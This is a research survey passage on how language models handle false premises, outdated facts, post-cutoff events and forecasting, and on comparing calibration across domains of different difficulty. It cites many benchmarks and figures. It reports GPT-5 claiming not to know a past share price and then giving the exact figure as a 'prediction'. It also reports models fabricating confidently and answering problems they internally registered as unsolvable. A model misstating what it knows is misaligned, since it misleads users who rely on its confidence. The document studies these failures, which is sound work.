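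Sampling can reveal fabrication if the question leaves room for different inventions. Pandey and colleagues drew five answers to each question from the Apple model and had the system abstain when the answers disagreed. On 76 questions with false premises, this cut confident fabrication from 75.0% to 2.6%. On ordinary factual questions, the system answered only 28% of the time, though its accuracy on those it answered rose from 43% to 83%. Sampling would probably fail on the airline question, because the name of the crash suggests the same wrong answer every time.

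A more direct approach is to ask the model whether something exists before asking anything else about it. PhantomBench suggests that this would catch many fabrications, but Jung and Gonen did not test the two questions in sequence, and the core models still answered that 16.2% of the invented concepts exist.

### False premises about real things

A broader benchmark, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), includes FalseQA and other sets of questions with false premises among its 20 datasets. It contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions with unknown answers and problems with missing information. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. Their main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Llama 3.1 8B classified each response as an abstention or not, and was right on 88%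 of a hand-labelled sample.

Models did well on questions with unknown answers, scoring near-perfectly on one dataset, but struggled with false premises and the other kinds of unanswerable question. This fits the idea that a model can learn from its training data that nobody knows something, but to spot a false premise, it has to compare the question with what it has learned. Going from 8 to 405 billion parameters in the Llama 3.1 family barely changed average recall.

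Kirichenko and colleagues also ran a better-controlled test of reasoning than PhantomBench did, comparing two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average across the datasets, and the final answers were often definite even when the reasoning before them expressed doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar result in mathematics, where reasoning models internally registered that a problem had no solution but did not abstain. The effect may differ for false premises, since OpenAI's reasoning model o1 beat GPT-4o on two of the false-premise datasets despite doing worse overall. Those two models differ in more than reasoning, so the comparison is only suggestive.

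A system prompt describing when to abstain led both standard and reasoning models to abstain on more of the questions where they should, without many more unnecessary abstentions. At least part of the failure to abstain therefore comes from models' default behavior, which is consistent with grading that rewards guessing.

Developers now run tests of this kind before release. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a section on false-premise questions, and *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, lists resistance to false premises among the properties tested. According to the summary, Mythos Preview had the best results of any Claude model tested on nearly every honesty metric. This suggests progress since the models in AbstentionBench, but the comparison includes only Claude models and covers honesty overall, without a separate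 rate for false premises.

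## Questions about events after the training data ends

A language model may be unable to tell a real event that happened after its training data ends from an invented one. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark of dated news events, gives the example of the boxer George Foreman, who died on 21 March 2025. A model whose data ends before then may say he is still alive when asked for the date of his death. A model that rejected every premise it could not confirm would do well on PhantomBench but would also deny real events that happened after its data ends.

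The passage of time causes three different problems, and good confidence means something different in each.

| Case | Example | Good confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated fact | Who coaches Paris Saint-Germain? | Confidence in the remembered answer, times the chance that it is still true |
| Unseen event | Who won last week's match? | The chance that a guess based on older information is right |
| Forecast | Will interest rates fall next month? | The same, but nobody knows the outcome yet |

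A model without web search has the same kind of evidence about an event that happened after its training data ends as it has about a future event. But people already know how the past event turned out, so the outcome can leak into a test.

### How long facts stay true

Suppose that facts of some type last four years on average and change at a constant rate. The chance that one of them is still true $t$ years after the cutoff is $e^{-t/4}$. If a model recalls the answer with 90% confidence, its confidence two years after the cutoff should be

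$$0.9\times e^{-2/4}\approx0.55.$$

For facts that last 100 years on average, confidence should still be 0.88. A constant rate of change does not depend on how long the current answer has been true. That is reasonable for a football coach, who might leave at any time, but not for a president with a fixed term, who is most likely to be replaced just after an election.

In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) tested whether a model handles later years better if its training text includes dates. They trained versions of T5, a model that fills in blanks, on news from 2010 to 2018 and tested them on 2019 and 2020 as well. The table gives perplexity on news, where lower means better prediction, and F1 on facts that change over time. F1 measures word overlap with the right answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

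| Training | Perplexity, 2010–18 | Perplexity, 2019–20 | F1, 2010–18 | F1, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years together, no dates | 11.68 | 14.37 | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| A separate model for each year | 13.62 | 23.30 | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| All years together, each text marked with its year | 11.33 | 13.58 | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The model with dates did best on the later years, but none of the models could predict facts that changed after 2018. Dates only helped the model keep answers that were still correct.

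Dhingra and colleagues also wrote 86 queries about future years, some about things that change often (the host city of an awards show) and some about things that never do (the location of a landmark). An older version of T5 had the same low entropy for every year and every type of query. In the models trained on news from all the years, entropy rose for later years and was highest for facts that change most often. In the model with dates, entropy for stable facts also stayed nearly constant until 2022. Dhingra and colleagues call this better calibration. Their results show that uncertainty was higher where it should be, but they had no outcomes to test whether the amount of uncertainty was right.

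In *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, Zhang and Choi (2023) compared models' confidence with whether their answers were correct. They trained a separate model to predict how long a fact stays true, then multiplied the confidence in each answer by the predicted chance that the fact was still true, given the time since training. They tested T5, which answers from memory, and DPR, which looks up passages in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The answers to 157 of the 322 search queries in their test set had changed between 2018 and 2021.

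| Answer key and adjustment | T5, ECE | T5, AUROC | DPR, ECE | DPR, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, none | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| 2021, none | 0.265 | 0.766 | 0.433 | 0.629 |
| 2021, every confidence lowered equally | 0.180 | 0.757 | 0.259 | 0.627 |
| 2021, lowered by predicted lifetime | 0.131 | 0.765 | 0.235 | 0.654 |
| 2021, set to zero if the answer had changed | 0.116 | 0.749 | 0.172 | 0.708 |

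Graded against the 2021 answer key instead of the 2018 one, T5's accuracy fell from 36.0% to 17.4% and DPR's from 37.9% to 17.1%. Confidence did not fall, because the same systems were answering the same questions and only the correct answers had changed. This is an extreme case of the pattern seen in classifiers, and harder questions can't explain it.

The lifetime correction brought expected calibration error (ECE) back to about its 2018 level for both systems. Most of the improvement came from lower confidence overall, since lowering confidence equally for every answer achieved 63% of it for T5 and 88% for DPR. Ranking improved slightly for DPR and not at all for T5.

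When Zhang and Choi asked GPT-4 the same questions, it declined to answer 95% of those whose answers had changed and 79% of those whose answers had not. It evidently declined because the answers might have changed, without a good estimate of how likely that was.

#### Can a model's own signals detect an outdated fact?

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested six assistants with up to 9 billion parameters on 3,511 questions about who governs, coaches, chairs or owns something. They labelled each question by whether its answer had changed since the model's cutoff. All the questions in the main test concerned years after the cutoff, so the year alone could not reveal the label.

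| Signal | Mean AUROC for detecting a changed fact |
|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.52 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.54 |
| SAPLMA (probe trained on correctness) | 0.55 |
| Constant-rate formula | 0.71 |
| Probe trained on whether facts had changed | 0.87 |

The constant-rate formula is the one in the worked example, with the rate set by how often the answer had changed before the cutoff. It beat every confidence signal without using the model. Its score covers the 92% of questions whose answers had changed at least once before the cutoff. On the same questions, the probe trained on changes scored 0.905.

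Confidence can still help find wrong answers here despite its low AUROC. In a simulation where the system could look up 20% of the questions, choosing those with the highest first-token entropy caught 45% of the outdated answers, while random choice would catch about 20%. The formula caught 49% and the probe caught 63%.

It is less clear how a model's hidden states can reflect a change that came after its training. The probe may detect how often a position changes hands and how recent the last known holder is. It was less accurate on facts that rarely appear with a date in the Dolma corpus. Its AUROC was 0.945 for the quarter of facts with the most dated mentions and 0.782 for the quarter with the fewest.

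### Why a model may not know its cutoff date

To discount old facts, a model needs the date its training data ends and today's date, and it may have neither. Developers publish a cutoff date, but *Dated Data* (2024) found that a model's effective cutoff for a particular source can be much earlier. This cutoff is estimated by testing which of several successive versions of the same documents the model predicts best. The effective cutoff can be earlier because new web crawls contain a lot of old text, and imperfect removal of duplicates leaves many old copies of a page in the training data.

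A model's knowledge can also extend past its published cutoff date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that this date may cover only pretraining, while post-training data contains some newer information. It describes a model that denied knowing about anything after its stated cutoff, although its knowledge could extend a few months further. *LLMLagBench* found several partial cutoffs within one model, and some models that misstated their cutoffs.

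Language models usually get today's date from the prompt. Some chat templates insert the training cutoff and the current date before the conversation starts. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) reports that setting the date to 25 February 1941 lowered Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on MMLU by 18.8 percentage points, largely because the model refused to answer. The drop was only 5.2 points when accuracy was measured from the probabilities of the answer letters, so the date mostly affected whether the model answered rather than its knowledge.

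### Accuracy and confidence on each side of the cutoff

Comparing questions from before and after a cutoff is informative only if the two sets are equally hard, and often they are not. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), GPT-4o correctly judged 80.5% of claims from after its cutoff and 72.6% of claims from before it. The later claims were probably easier, so comparing calibration on the two sets would also have mixed the effect of time with the effect of difficulty.

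Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, come closest to a fair comparison. They wrote questions about monthly US economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions from 1999 to 2026, so the same types of question appear before and after every training cutoff. Each numerical question had four options, spaced about one typical monthly change apart. They excluded numerical questions that a model could answer by repeating the previous month's value, and weighted the three possible rate decisions equally. Guessing gives an accuracy of about 27%.

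The table compares how often models claimed to know the answer with their accuracy. The claims come from a prompt that paired each option with either "I know this value" or "I do not know this value". The accuracy figures come from another prompt, which told the model to answer as if on a date just before the event.

| Model | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | Claimed to know, before | Claimed to know, after |
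|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 39% | 54% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45% | 32% | 43% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 33% | 40% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51% | 29% | 78% | 22% |

Qian and colleagues divided "before" from "after" at the point where they measured a fall in the model's accuracy, so some fall between the two periods is guaranteed. How often the models claimed to know is more informative. GPT-5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 almost stopped claiming to know after that point, rather than staying confident as their accuracy fell. These claims aren't probabilities, so they can't be used to calculate an expected calibration error (ECE).

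Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it kept claiming to know answers until the first quarter of 2023. Its developer gives a cutoff of December 2023. The claims may therefore depend more on the date in the question than on whether the model has the answer. GPT-5's measured knowledge, its claims and its published cutoff all ended in the same quarter, so judging from the date alone whether it knew an answer would have worked well.

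GPT-5's claims about which facts it knew were less useful when the facts came from the same period. Overall, it was right on 95% of the facts it claimed to know and 61% of those it said it did not know, a gap of 34 points. When Qian and colleagues compared only facts from the same period, the gap shrank to 18 points, so about half of the original gap came from separating older facts from newer ones.

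Other assistants vary widely in how often they refuse to answer questions about events after their training cutoff. In *LLMLagBench*, refusal rates on these questions ranged from 13% for Gemma 3 4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. As with invented entities, post-training seems to strongly influence whether a model guesses.

### Calibration on forecasting questions

In forecasting benchmarks, models give probabilities, so calibration can be measured directly. Most benchmarks use questions from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes such as elections and sports results. The simplest baseline is a base-rate predictor, which gives every question a probability equal to the share of all the questions that resolved "yes". This predictor is perfectly calibrated, but it can't rank questions by how likely they are to resolve "yes".

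In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without search or any other context. Half of the questions resolved by the end of 2024 and half after the middle of 2025. The table shows Brier scores.

| Forecaster | Earlier questions | Later questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.196 | 0.186 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.220 | 0.189 |
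| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.211 | 0.183 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.211 | 0.192 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.264 | 0.234 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.231 | 0.210 |
| Base-rate predictor | 0.233 | 0.216 |

Every model did better on the later questions, but the base-rate predictor's score shows that these were easier, so the improvement doesn't mean that crossing the cutoff is harmless. The Qwen models are a useful control because their data ends in October 2023, before most or all of the questions in both halves resolved. Their scores improved by 0.026 on average, compared with 0.022 for the Claude models, so the Claude models gained little from having data that covered the earlier period. Opus 4.1 is the only Claude model whose listed cutoff comes before all of the later questions, which makes the comparison even less clear.

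One Opus model's forecasts were better calibrated but less informative on the later questions. The part of its Brier score that penalises miscalibration fell from 0.023 to 0.012, and the part that rewards ranking fell from 0.048 to 0.034. The models' errors also became more alike, with an average correlation of 0.62 on the later questions compared with 0.42 on the earlier ones. Li, Li and Cong suggest that the models were all hedging towards the base rate.

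*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) reports much worse calibration on 300 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market, that all resolved after the models' cutoffs. The published ECE ranges from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2, but the larger values are probably inflated. The prompt asked for the probability of "yes", and GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50% only once, although most outcomes were "no" and its answers were right 65% of the time. It seems to have stated its confidence in whichever answer it chose. If so, an answer of "no, 95%" was scored as a 95% chance of "yes", which counts as a large error when "no" was correct.

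Average confidence minus accuracy is safer, because it does not depend on this confusion to the same extent.

| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 points |

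All five models were overconfident, but by much less than the published ECE values imply. Always answering "no" would have been right 60% of the time. Without a matching set of questions from before the cutoffs, the results don't show whether the models were more overconfident than usual.

#### Models and human forecasters

The best forecasting systems now perform about as well as the best human forecasters. ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In an earlier Forecasting Research Institute report, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, GPT-4.5 was the best model but was less accurate than superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 compared with their 0.081. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity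 with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. This comparison relies on extrapolation because the human forecasts date from 2024.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a similar result from a direct contest. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that it is unclear how far the bots' skill extends to less traditional questions, such as conditional forecasts.

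These results are for systems that can search, combine several models and adjust their forecasts, so they provide little evidence about one model's unaided confidence. The scores also combine accuracy and calibration. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much calibration alone can contribute. A correction trained on outcomes and human forecasts lowered Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125, while the human baseline was 0.061. AUROC rose only from 0.723 to 0.742, compared with 0.958 for the humans. Most of the remaining gap was therefore because the model was worse at telling which events would happen, perhaps because the humans had more recent information.

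### Why forecasts can look calibrated when old facts do not

The wording of a forecasting question shows that its answer is uncertain, because it refers to the future, asks for a probability and usually allows only two outcomes. A model that knows nothing about the event can still score well on calibration by staying near the base rate. Nothing in the wording of a question such as "Who coaches Paris Saint-Germain?" shows that the answer may have changed since the cutoff, and the training data may contain thousands of pages that support the old answer. A model can therefore be overconfident that the answer is current even when its high confidence that it remembers the answer is justified.

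Good calibration on forecasts is therefore poor evidence that a model will discount outdated facts. A model might discount them if the prompt prominently stated today's date and asked how likely the answer was to have changed, but none of these studies tests that prompt on current models.

#### Leaks, search and old answer keys

Leaked outcomes make a model look like a better forecaster than it is. Suppose a model is 65% accurate on genuine forecasts, with an average confidence of 75%. If a fifth of the questions have leaked, and the model answers those with 95% confidence and 95% accuracy, its overall accuracy rises to 71% and its overconfidence falls from 10 points to 8. AUROC would probably rise too, because the model is both more confident and more accurate on the leaked questions than on the rest.

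Telling the model to ignore what it knows does not solve this problem. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as of a past date, the share of answers it claimed to already know fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed (76% to 75%). It said it did not know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then "predicted" the exact figure, $55.51. ForecastBench avoids the problem by using questions that are still unresolved when the model answers.

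Web search changes what both tests measure. On questions about outdated facts, it can supply the current answer, so a good score reflects the search engine and the model's use of it. On forecasts about past events, it can return pages written after the outcome. On forecasts about events that haven't happened yet, it can still find other people's predictions. According to 2024 results listed in *Foresight Arena* (2026), the best language model on ForecastBench had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.136 without access to the crowd's forecast and 0.122 with it.

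Outdated answer keys can make a model look overconfident when its answer is correct. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that between 24% and 64% of the time-sensitive questions in the benchmarks it examined had outdated answers by July 2025. A model with newer data can give the current answer with justified confidence and still be marked wrong.

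## Comparing calibration between domains of different difficulty

Suppose a model states 85% confidence in every answer. If it gets 90% of the questions right in one domain and 40% in another, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 5 percentage points in the first and 45 in the second. The larger error should matter to users in the second domain, where most of the model's answers are wrong. But it doesn't show that the model got worse at estimating its uncertainty there, because the model stated the same confidence in both domains and only its accuracy changed.

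Some current models vary their confidence little from one answer to the next. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering by AI agents, GPT-5.6-sol reported 90% to 100% confidence in almost all of its answers, while Fable 5 varied its confidence more.

ECE can also improve with little change in confidence. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested GPT-4o on SimpleQA questions, first without answer options and then with four. ECE fell from 0.450 to 0.037. Accuracy rose from 35% to 73%, which would have lowered ECE by about 0.38 even if GPT-4o had stated the same confidence both times.

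Pooling domains can hide calibration errors. Suppose a model's confidence is always 80%, and its accuracy is 90% in one domain and 70% in another of equal size. Pooled accuracy is 80%, so the pooled ECE is zero, even though confidence is 10 points too low in the first domain and 10 points too high in the second. Averaging the two domains' ECEs gives the more useful figure of 10 points.

Pooling can also raise AUROC, as in the simulation by Xia and colleagues. If the model gives every answer in the first domain 90% confidence and every answer in the second 70%, its AUROC is 0.5 in each domain but 0.66 for the pooled answers.

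### What to report instead

The three parts of the Brier score are useful separately. The base-rate term, $\bar o(1-\bar o)$, depends only on accuracy. The calibration term is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Resolution is subtracted, so it improves the score by lowering it when a model puts answers with different success rates into different bins. The table applies these measures to the model that always states 85%.

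| Measure | 90% accuracy | 40% accuracy | Use in comparing domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.85 | 0.85 | Shows whether confidence changed at all |
| Signed overconfidence | −0.05 | 0.45 | Gives the direction of the error, but still moves with accuracy |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | Compares ranking at different accuracies, but ignores the level of confidence |
| Brier score | 0.0925 | 0.4425 | Compares models on the same questions, not domains |
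| Base-rate term | 0.09 | 0.24 | Depends on accuracy alone |
| Calibration term | 0.0025 | 0.2025 | Has the same problem as ECE |
| Resolution | 0 | 0 | Cannot exceed the base-rate term, so is small when accuracy is near 0% or 100% |

The base-rate term is also the Brier score of a base-rate predictor, which assigns every question a confidence equal to the overall accuracy. A model with a worse score than this would have scored better by using that same confidence for every question.

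*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) provides a severe example. A model stated its chance of solving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its average estimate was 62%, but it solved nine (10%). The published results for each band of confidence give a base-rate term of 0.093, a calibration term of 0.267 and a resolution of 0.010. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives 0.350, which differs from the reported Brier score of 0.351 only because of small variations within the bands. Always stating 50% would have scored 0.25, and always stating 10% would have scored 0.093. The AUROC was still 0.714, so the model's confidence could have helped choose which conjectures to attempt first.

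In that study, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 5.5% to 18.5%, so average confidence was at least 43 points too high for any rate in that range. How well confidence ranked successes above failures is much less certain. With only nine successes, the AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.2 in either direction, by a standard approximation.

Chance alone also inflates ECE in small samples. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at 70% confidence, the expected gap between its confidence and accuracy is about 11 points. With 1,000 answers, it is about 1 point. A model can therefore look worse calibrated on a small specialist test set than on a large general one just because of the difference in size.

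A baseline should also suit the model's accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compares the Brier scores of 15 models to 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence each time. Five models did worse. This baseline is lenient for accurate models, since a model that is right 80% of the time could beat it with a score of 0.16 by always stating 80%. A human tester with 70.5% accuracy had a Brier score of 0.105, about half the score for always stating 70.5%.

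### The hard–easy effect

People tend to be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested for this effect in 11 models from 2024 and 2025, using six sets of questions. On multiple-choice questions, the models gave a probability for every option, and the one with the highest probability counted as the answer.

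Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. These values depend on the weighting. The published figures for individual sets average 80% and 73% if sets are weighted equally, or 81% and 72% if questions are weighted equally. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 7 to 9 points in every case. The table averages the 11 models' figures on each set.

| Questions | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
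|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science trivia) | 96% | 91% | −5 points |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 94% | 82% | −12 points |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 82% | 92% | 10 points |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 59% | 84% | 25 points |
| LifeEval (age at death) | 53% | 61% | 7 points |
| HaluEval (judging a supplied answer) | 52% | 69% | 17 points |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the other four, but calibration didn't follow difficulty exactly. Accuracy was almost the same on SciQ and SAT-EN, yet the models were more underconfident on SAT-EN's reading passages. HaluEval's 52% is the share of supplied answers that were true, not a measure of difficulty. A model that judged every answer correctly would have had an average confidence of 52%.

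The logic puzzles provide the clearest evidence because accuracy varied so much between models on the same questions. Four models got more than 95% right, with an ECE between 0.01 and 0.15. The other seven got between 29% and 45% right, with an ECE between 0.32 and 0.57. The weaker group's average accuracy was 59 points lower, but its average confidence was only 16 points lower. Both groups were tested on the same domain, so the difference in ECE can't be due to the domain.

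Michael and colleagues kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable format, which left 86 of the 230 logic puzzles. They also dropped 54 replies in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe". These exclusions could have removed some of the cases where models expressed the most doubt.

### LifeEval: difficulty with known probabilities

Different question sets vary in subject and format as well as difficulty. To isolate difficulty, Michael and colleagues wrote LifeEval, in which every question has the same form. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses their age at death and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

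US life tables give the true probability. Let $q_i$ be the chance that someone of that sex who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. For a person who has reached age $a$, a guess of $k$ is within $r$ years with probability

$$p=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r}q_i\prod_{j=a}^{i-1}(1-q_j).$$

The product is the chance of surviving to age $i$. Difficulty is 1 minus the highest value of $p$ any guess could achieve, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what is hard.

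When the guess had to be within one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The hard–easy effect therefore appears even when the task stays the same.

Five of the models were reasoning models and six were chat models. The two groups made almost equally good guesses but differed greatly in their confidence.

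| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean true probability of their guesses | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Mean confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Increase in overconfidence per unit of difficulty | 0.168 | 0.732 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |

The increase in overconfidence would be about 1 for a model whose confidence didn't change with difficulty and 0 for one whose confidence fell as much as the true probability did. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, so its confidence of roughly 80% barely changed with difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.053. The division between chat and reasoning models isn't perfect, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Michael and colleagues class as a chat model, scored 0.192.

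Some reasoning models may have memorized the life tables. An automated judge found strong evidence of this in 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies and a similar share of DeepSeek-R1's. But it found almost none for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, whose ECEs were still only 0.040 and 0.063. So memorization can't explain the whole advantage of reasoning models.

LifeEval's prompts reveal how difficult each question is, because anyone can see that guessing within one year is harder than guessing within 20. Unfamiliar questions lack this cue, so a question about an obscure village may look exactly like one about a capital city. The advantage of reasoning was also inconsistent on other question sets. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 had an average confidence of 96% in HaluEval's answers, nearly half of which were false.

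### Regression to the mean

The simplest explanation of the hard–easy effect is that confidence is a noisy measure of accuracy. Let $a_d$ be accuracy in domain $d$ and suppose that mean confidence there is

$$\bar c_d=m+\lambda(a_d-m),$$

where $m$ is the accuracy at which the two agree and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely confidence follows accuracy. Overconfidence is then

$$\bar c_d-a_d=(1-\lambda)(m-a_d).$$

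With $m=0.85$ and $\lambda=0.3$, the model is underconfident by 7 points where its accuracy is 95% and overconfident by 31.5 points where its accuracy is 40%. This overconfidence can arise without any failure specific to the hard domain.

This can happen even if the model makes the best possible use of its information. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes an account by the psychologists Moore and Healy in which people have imperfect information about their own performance, so their estimates fall between their actual score and a typical one. The model in the pooling example that always stated 80% could be doing the same. If it can't tell the 90% domain from the 70% domain, it should state 80% in both.

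The hard–easy effect alone is therefore weak evidence of a defect. Overall overconfidence, like the 7 to 9 points that Michael and colleagues found, needs another explanation, because regression to the mean only moves errors between hard and easy questions. Michael and colleagues suggest that part of this overconfidence comes from "unknown unknowns", relevant facts that a model lacks without any sign that they are missing.

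Unfamiliarity could act like any other difficulty, lowering accuracy while confidence falls by less. Or it could have a separate effect, removing information the model would have used to detect an error, which would lower $\lambda$. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by comparing familiar and unfamiliar questions on which the same model has the same accuracy. If unfamiliarity has a separate effect, overconfidence will be higher on the unfamiliar questions. Outdated facts are an extreme case where $\lambda$ is 0.

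### Subjects compared at equal accuracy

Xu and colleagues asked three models physics, chemistry and biology questions at high-school, college and expert level. Expected calibration error (ECE) varied widely. For GPT-4o, it ranged from 2.9 points on high-school biology to 48.5 on expert chemistry. But most of that variation disappears if we compare only question sets with similar accuracy.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | ECE |
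|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | High-school physics | 72.0% | 20.6 points |
| GPT-4o | Expert biology | 68.6% | 20.1 points |
| GPT-4o | College physics | 67.0% | 25.3 points |
| Llama 3 70B | College chemistry | 56.0% | 29.9 points |
| Llama 3 70B | Expert biology | 54.3% | 29.9 points |
| Llama 3 70B | College physics | 53.0% | 32.8 points |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | College physics | 52.0% | 37.0 points |
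| Claude 3 Sonnet | High-school physics | 48.7% | 40.9 points |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Expert biology | 47.1% | 39.9 points |

The level of the questions also makes little difference to calibration here, since models were about as well calibrated on expert biology as on school or college physics that was equally hard for them. But all three subjects are common in textbooks and on the web, so this comparison is weak evidence about fields that training barely covered.

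Chhikara's results for GPT-4o follow a similar pattern. ECE rose from 0.071 on TriviaQA (90% accuracy) to 0.315 on the medium-difficulty FaVIQ (56%) and 0.450 on SimpleQA (35%). If all of this error is overconfidence, mean confidence fell by about 17 points from TriviaQA to SimpleQA, while accuracy fell by 55. The same calculation on data from Xu and colleagues gives a 9-point fall in GPT-4o's confidence from high-school physics to expert chemistry, while accuracy fell by 37. In both studies, confidence thus fell about a quarter to a third as much as accuracy.

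Chhikara also reports persistent miscalibration on questions about people. That finding needs the same check, because names may be harder to recall than other kinds of answer.

A method that lowers confidence everywhere will look good in hard domains and bad in easy ones. Xu and colleagues asked models how many of ten questions they could answer, separately from asking for the answers. This cut GPT-4o's ECE on expert chemistry from 48.5 to 16.1 points. For Llama 3 70B on college biology, where accuracy was 90%, ECE rose from 1.4 to 17.1. GPT-4o's estimates also followed difficulty more closely, so the gain didn't come only from lower average confidence. But a single estimate for ten questions can't show which answers to trust.

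#### When the type of question matters

Even when a model is equally accurate in two domains, its confidence may be better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones in one than in the other. A model can be 70% accurate because it has a 70% chance of getting each question right, which leaves no difference between questions for confidence to rank. It can also be 70% accurate because it always gets the same 70% of questions right, which a good confidence signal could identify perfectly.

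Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, tested 12 models on 38 tasks in eight domains. After each answer, the models rated their confidence and six other things, including how much effort the task took. For most models, low effort predicted success better than high confidence did. The researchers then modelled how AUROC depended on the type of task, controlling for difficulty and for differences between models. Errors were easier to predict on recall or recognition tasks than on multi-step reasoning tasks. Difficulty had no significant effect overall, although among reasoning tasks, errors were easier to predict on the easier ones. The control for difficulty was coarse, with only two levels, but the results suggest that the type of task affects AUROC in a way that accuracy alone doesn't explain.

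The number of correct answers can matter even more. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) wrote 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six correct answers, using the same templates and types of fact. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 70B.

| | One correct answer | Six correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 61.7% |
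| Agreement between samples | 51.3% | 35.9% |
| Stated confidence | 94.8% | 92.3% |

Confidence estimates based on sampling consistency went from 3 points of overconfidence to 26 points of underconfidence as the questions became easier. When a question has several correct answers, the samples divide among them, which lowers the confidence estimate for each. Asked for an over-the-counter headache drug, a model might name acetaminophen in 6 of 20 samples and ibuprofen in 12. The confidence estimate for acetaminophen is then only 0.3, although 18 of the 20 answers are correct. Mixing questions with different numbers of correct answers also lowered AUROC for most of the methods tested.

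Two domains can therefore differ in calibration because their questions have different numbers of right answers, regardless of what the model knows about either domain. Stated confidence varied much less with the number of right answers, but it was far too high throughout.

The unknowable questions in *ConfidenceBench* also depart from the hard–easy pattern, which would predict overconfidence. Models recognized that they were guessing and stated 25% confidence, but were right far more often than that. Obviously unanswerable questions can therefore make models underconfident.

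### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known calibration figures for hard questions come from a benchmark of 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, most of them at graduate level or above. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, asked models for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. They report root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level proofs, also uses:

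$$\mathrm{RMSCE}=\sqrt{\sum_{k}\frac{|B_k|}{N}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_k)-\mathrm{conf}(B_k)\bigr)^2}.$$

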